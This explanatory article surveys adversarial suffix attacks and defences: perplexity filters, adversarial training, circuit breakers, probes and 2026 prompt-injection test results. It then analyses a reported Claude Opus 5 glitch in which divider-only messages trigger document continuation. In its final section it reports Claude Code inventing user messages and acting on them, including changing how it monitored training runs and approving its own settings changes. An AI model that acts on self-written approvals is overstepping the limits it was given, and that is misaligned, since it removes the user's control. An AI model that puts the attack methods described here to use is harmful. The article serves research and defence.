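Ordinary text can hide a short nonsense string by lowering the prompt's overall perplexity. If 100 normal tokens have a perplexity of 20 and 20 nonsense tokens have one of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 50. A filter that checks 20 tokens at a time would still find the stretch with a perplexity of 5,000.

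*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that filters stopped standard nonsense suffixes. When the search for suffixes also favored probable text, almost all the strings passed the simple filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The filter also wrongly flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

Google had similar results with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against nonsense strings but poorly against readable attacks, and warns of false alarms on code, links and maths. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced universal triggers that look natural and are harder to detect.

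#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model practise on the inputs that currently fool it. With model weights $\theta$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes an attacker may make. This addresses the cause that Ilyas and colleagues propose, because it discourages the model from relying on fragile features. It can also lower accuracy on normal inputs, since those features are useful there. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, calls it one of the few methods that have reliably made models more robust.

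In adversarial training on text, the inner maximum (the input that gives the model the highest loss) is hard to find because no program can check every possible string. The model therefore trains only on the strings the search finds, and a better search may find others.

#### Training on internal representations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) presents a defence meant to avoid this dependence on particular attacks. It trains a model to divert the hidden states that lead to harmful output, whatever prompt produced them, and uses a second set of examples to preserve normal behaviour. In tests with software tools, a Llama 3 8B model trained this way resisted harmful requests and kept its ordinary ability to use tools.

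Schwinn replied with an attack that succeeded 100% of the time. It changed the input embeddings directly, which requires access to the model's weights and produces vectors that no text can create. The result disproves the strongest claim for circuit breakers, that they withstand unrestricted changes to embeddings. It is much weaker evidence that someone who can only type text could get past them.

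Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the suffix's influence just before the answer, without retraining the model. This at least halved the attacks' success rate and had little effect on normal use.

#### Separate classifiers

A second system can check the conversation, so that a string has to get past both it and the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines separate classifiers with probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's hidden states. The paper tests them on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain dangerous information. It sets every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, or 1,000 in a million, compared with 100,000 for a filter that flags one in ten.

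The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. This matters because if two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, compared with 10% when they miss the same attacks.

Probing hidden states is a promising way to detect nonsense strings in particular. In the 2025 study of optimised prompts, probes distinguished optimised from natural prompts with high accuracy using only a few coordinates of the hidden states, even though both kinds led to similar output. The study did not test strings optimised to fool the probe as well as steer the model.

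### How do 2026 models fare?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user. The attacks were of many kinds, so the results don't isolate nonsense strings. One test used 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

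| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The Claude models had no extra safeguards in this test, while the other companies' models may have had some.

A second test used an automated attacker that improves with practice. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. With extended reasoning switched on, the results were:

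| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 | 0.41% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |

More than 99% of attempts against Opus 5 failed, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about two-thirds of the scenarios, so the weaknesses were concentrated in some of them. Probes helped Opus 5 considerably but made little difference for Mythos 5, where the rise from 8 to 11 scenarios is probably due to chance. The attacker had practised on earlier models, and one that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

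Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack the safeguards against harmful hacking requests. One group spent about 100 hours and completed a single task, using a prompt written for that task, but found no new universal method.

### Why stopping known strings is not enough

A list of known strings covers almost none of the possible ones. GPT-2 has roughly 10^94 possible 20-token strings. Even if only one in 10^80 of them worked, there would be 10^14 working strings, and blocking a million would leave 99.999999% of those.

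Many of these strings are slight variations of one another. In the ten-token prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, 76% of the tokens that remained after pruning had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged, and the median number of substitutes was 15. If five tokens in a prompt each had 15 substitutes and the swaps didn't interfere with one another, the prompt would have about a million equivalent versions. Those prompts were harmless and the models small, but the same flexibility in adversarial strings would make a blocklist of exact strings ineffective.

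A defence that recognises general features of known strings does better, but an attacker can search again with the defence in place. The perplexity filters, for example, caught the original suffixes but missed many of the adapted ones. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can therefore give a false sense of security. A fairer test repeats the search against the defended model, but even if that search fails, another method or more attempts might succeed.

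## What happens when a model misreads where the user's message ends?

People found this failure without a search program. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and three days later people on X were sharing short messages that made it behave strangely. Some messages referred to text that wasn't there, such as "see the below" followed by a dash. Others contained only a divider, the kind of line that separates sections of a document. Opus 5 sometimes sensibly asked what the user meant, but at other times it wrote a short story, a technical specification, a message from an invented user or a whole conversation.

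In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) describes getting both kinds of reply to the same message, "see the below —". Opus 5 first answered that nothing had arrived. When he retried the message unchanged, it wrote a short, accurate biography of his late father, whose name and profession he had once mentioned to it. Later attempts produced a request for a darker version of a children's story about a duck, and a journal's rejection letter for a study he had never conducted.

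### Measuring the effect

*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things blog, 2026) reports the most systematic test. It consisted of 649 calls through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several companies, and 720 to Anthropic's own programming interface. Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked the results.

One experiment on Bedrock compared 15 inputs, each sent as the whole message with no system prompt (the opening instructions a developer normally supplies):

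| Whole message | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Two number signs | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| Three dashes | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
| Three equals signs | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| HTML tag for a horizontal line, and five similar inputs | 84 to 223 |
| Two dashes | 96 |
| One dash | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The blogger concludes that the trigger is Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with punctuation. In Markdown, number signs begin a heading and three dashes draw a line across the page. Two dashes have no such meaning, and the HTML tag that draws the same line had no effect.

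This rule doesn't quite fit the table. Three equals signs triggered longer replies, even though they do nothing in Markdown unless they stand under a line of text. A single dash and "1." can both begin a Markdown list, but neither had an effect. The triggers may be better described as marks that people use to divide long documents into sections.

The averages are also rough, because the experiment made only 72 calls, about five per input. Ten identical calls with three dashes produced replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. One reply of 4,867 tokens is enough to raise a five-call average above 1,000, even if the other four are only 60 tokens each, so the ranking of the triggers is unreliable, and three asterisks may not be a trigger at all. The contrast between two dashes and three is more reliable. In later tests without a system prompt, three dashes produced a document in at least 7 of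 12 calls. If two dashes did so equally often, five short replies in a row would happen only about 1% of the time.

### Is the model leaking hidden text?

Some replies began mid-word or with a bare colon, as if the start were missing, so many users suspected they were reading other people's prompts. Another theory was that the replies exposed part of the chat template, the hidden markers around each message.

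To test the template theory, the blogger sent three dashes followed by "layout: post", a common way to begin the settings at the top of a blog page. Replies started with "_id:", "_title:" and "_categories:", which extend the blogger's last word, "post", to "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". A fixed template can't depend on the last word a user typed. Text from another customer's prompt could fit this well only by coincidence, which is unlikely to happen in several replies.

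Nicholls can't rule out leaked prompts but considers them extremely unlikely. He also points out that many of the replies he received contained details from his own life, which Claude's memory feature had stored, and that even the invented user messages were full of Claude's favourite expressions, such as "load-bearing". The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* also reports suspecting a leak at first, then deciding that the model was completing what looked like an unfinished prompt.

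A software fault could also produce such completions. If the software failed to insert the marker that ends the user's message, the model would have no sign that its own turn had begun. This is unlikely, because when the blogger sent the fragment "The quick brown fo" as a control, the model remarked in all 12 replies that the message seemed cut off. A model that never received the end marker would probably have written "x jumps over the lazy dog". The effect also appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's interface, although the two may share some software.

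The remaining explanation is that Opus 5 receives the markers but still treats the message as an unfinished document and continues it, as a model would before chat training. This would explain why, when the blogger put "title: The Carto" below three dashes, Opus 5 completed the title instead of pointing out that it was incomplete. In a file, a cut-off title looks like work in progress rather than the error it would seem to be in ordinary prose.

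#### Weighing the markers against the message

One way to picture this is as a comparison of odds. For a message $m$,

$$\frac{P(\text{document}\mid m)}{P(\text{chat}\mid m)}=\frac{P(m\mid\text{document})}{P(m\mid\text{chat})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{document})}{P(\text{chat})}$$

The last fraction stands for everything outside the message, including the markers and any system prompt. Suppose the markers alone make a chat 1,000 times as likely as a document. Suppose also that three dashes are 5,000 times as common at this point in a document as they are as a complete chat message, while "hi" is ten times as common in a chat:

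| Message | System prompt | Odds of document to chat | Chance of a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hi" | none | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Three dashes | none | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Three dashes | vague, makes a chat twice as likely | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Three dashes | specific, makes a chat 1,000 times as likely | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Opus 5 computes anything like them. But they illustrate how a model can handle nearly every normal message correctly and still fail on a kind that almost never occurs in a chat, and why a few words of context could make a large difference.

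### Does the model forget its chat training?

The failure is only partly a return to the base model, the version that exists before chat training, though users often describe it that way. Opus 5 continues text from the middle of a word and writes both sides of a conversation, as base models do. But *Opus 5 Glitch Text* also notes Claude's usual style in the invented user messages, including frequent use of "genuinely". Chat training includes a great many user messages, so a model can imitate them without recalling any particular one.

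The subjects may come from chat training too. Many of the replies that users shared were about mental health crises, attempts to bypass safety rules, or AI consciousness. One commenter guesses that the model draws on its safety training. But people are more likely to post a disturbing reply than an ordinary one, and this commenter had mostly used the words "see the transcript below", which invite a conversation. Nicholls studies delusions linked to AI, and the replies he got constantly returned to that subject.

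Small changes in wording have a strong influence on what the model writes. Of 160 early replies in the blogger's tests, 8.75% had a first line containing "cartograph". The blogger then sent unfinished titles and counted how often Opus 5 completed them with a word for something missing, using a list of such words written in advance:

| Unfinished title | Completed with an absence |
|---|---|
| "The Cartographer of" | 10 of 12 |
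| "The Archivist of" | 15 of 24 |
| "The Gardener of" | 6 of 24 |
| "The Potter of" | 1 of 24 |
| "The Cobbler of" | 0 of 24 |

Typical completions for the cartographer were "Absence" and "Unwritten", while those for the cobbler were place names. The blogger suggests that titles for people who make maps or records tend to refer to missing things, while titles for people who make objects tend to name a village. The difference is large enough to be real, and Opus 5 had predicted the pattern before the blogger measured it, but the test covered only a handful of nouns. Labelling the text as a short story did not make the blacksmith's titles more like the cartographer's, so literary style alone doesn't explain the difference.

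#### Is it a way around safety rules?

The blogger thinks the model's safety training stayed intact, citing two replies in which Opus 5 rejected the idea that it has a hidden, unrestricted self. Two replies are little evidence, but Nicholls generated several hundred and found that Claude, when writing as itself, never complied with the harmful requests it had invented. He still disagrees that the safety training stayed intact, because some replies contained distressing scenes, including a suicide attempt narrated in his own voice. For most users, the greater risk is therefore upsetting text they did not ask for. A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* warns that the trick can get past the model's safeguards, but gives no example.

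Anthropic's interface also cut off 10.7% of the 720 direct calls as refusals, almost all in response to unfinished documents. The title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" led to a refusal in 12 of 12 calls. Without the number, or with a blacksmith instead of a cartographer, there were no refusals in 12 calls. A separate filter probably blocked these replies, because the interface counted 45 to 70 tokens of output for some of them but withheld nearly all the text. Nobody has explained why this combination triggers a refusal.

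### What stops it?

A system prompt that describes the situation works best. On Anthropic's interface, three dashes with no system prompt led to documents in 7 to 10 of 12 calls. The blogger then added one line saying that Claude is an AI assistant chatting with a user through a messaging interface, and all of the next 24 replies asked for clarification instead of producing a document. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", which mentions neither a user nor a conversation, still led to documents in 9 of 12 calls.

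Letting the model reason before it answers helps less consistently. On Bedrock, the highest reasoning setting cut the average reply from 2,794 tokens to 209, but each setting was tested with only four calls. On Anthropic's interface, the model still produced 10 documents in 12 calls when it reasoned without a system prompt. Adding the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." reduced that to one in 12. The model apparently needs some hint that it is in a conversation before it considers whether the message is complete.

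Ordinary chatbots can also have this problem, although the blogger concludes that they are safe. Even if no document appears in 24 calls, the true rate could be as high as 12%. The chat service claude.ai has a much longer system prompt, and the version published in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a chat interface and warns that a message may refer to a file the user forgot to attach. People still triggered the failure on claude.ai, and one commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports a success rate of about 70%.

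The type of message may explain this difference. The blogger tested the system prompt with bare dashes, while people on claude.ai mostly used "see the below" and a dash, which announces more text. Naming the kind of text, as in "see the story below", made Opus 5 write it. The trick did not work if the wording suggested an attached file. This fits the idea that the model needs a plausible alternative explanation for the missing text.

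### Other models and a possible fix

The failure also occurs in models other than Opus 5. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* and Nicholls report it in the previous model, Opus 4.8, and a commenter reproduced it in Claude Fable through the programming interface. The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, says Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, was unaffected, but it is only summarising an online discussion. None of these reports includes a count comparable to the blogger's.

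The evidence for a fix on claude.ai is indirect. The Daily Claude called the problem "likely already patched" on 31 July. Nicholls could still trigger it then, but from 2 August he could no longer do so reliably in Opus 5, while Opus 4.8 remained easier to trigger. Failed attempts alone are weak evidence, because one user failed more than 30 times on claude.ai and then succeeded through the API, and another found that some accounts never showed the effect. When Nicholls published his essay in August, Anthropic had not commented publicly. At the start of September, its system prompts page still listed only the July version, so any fix was probably in the model or the surrounding software.

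A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* recalls a character that had a similar effect in ChatGPT about a year earlier and was said to separate training texts, but gives no details. This resembles Nasr and colleagues' guess that repeated words make ChatGPT act as if a new document were starting.

### When the model writes the user's turn itself

A model can also misread where its own message ends. In two of the blogger's tests, Opus 5 wrote a message from an imaginary user, opened a section of private reasoning, and then treated the message as real. In one, the user was learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, and the message broke off at "Am I". The model reasoned about how the sentence would have ended and gave advice on the dough.

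The boundary between private reasoning and the visible reply can also fail. In one test with reasoning switched off, Opus 5 still printed its reasoning and drafted a suitable two-sentence reply within about 1,500 characters. It then got stuck repeating lines such as "Done." and "Final.", and delivered the reply about 4,000 characters later. Such stray markers appeared in only about 1% of the blogger's replies.

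These mistakes matter more when a model can act. Young reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes invented user messages beginning with "Human:" while monitoring training runs on its own. It then followed the instructions in them, for example by changing how it monitored the runs. Young saw this in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, before Opus 5 existed.

Another user describes a similar case from March 2026. Claude Code had asked whether to save some changes and update a settings file. A message then appeared approving both steps and choosing a new default, and Claude Code began work. The user interrupted and said they had not typed it. Claude Code agreed that the message was strange and dropped the plan.

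A commenter on Young's post suspects that the markers somehow failed, so the model mistook its own turn for the user's. The commenter adds that chat templates originally had to separate only system, user and assistant messages, whereas agents also produce reasoning and calls to other software. That gives a model more boundaries to confuse. However, the reports don't show whether the fault lay in the model or in Claude Code's handling of the text.

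Others worry that an agent could learn to invent permission for something it isn't otherwise allowed to do, such as skipping a failed test. There is no evidence that this has happened. Developers can guard against it without solving the underlying problem, because the program that runs the agent can distinguish messages a person typed from text the model wrote. It can require confirmation from the user before any risky step, even if the model has already written a confirmation itself.
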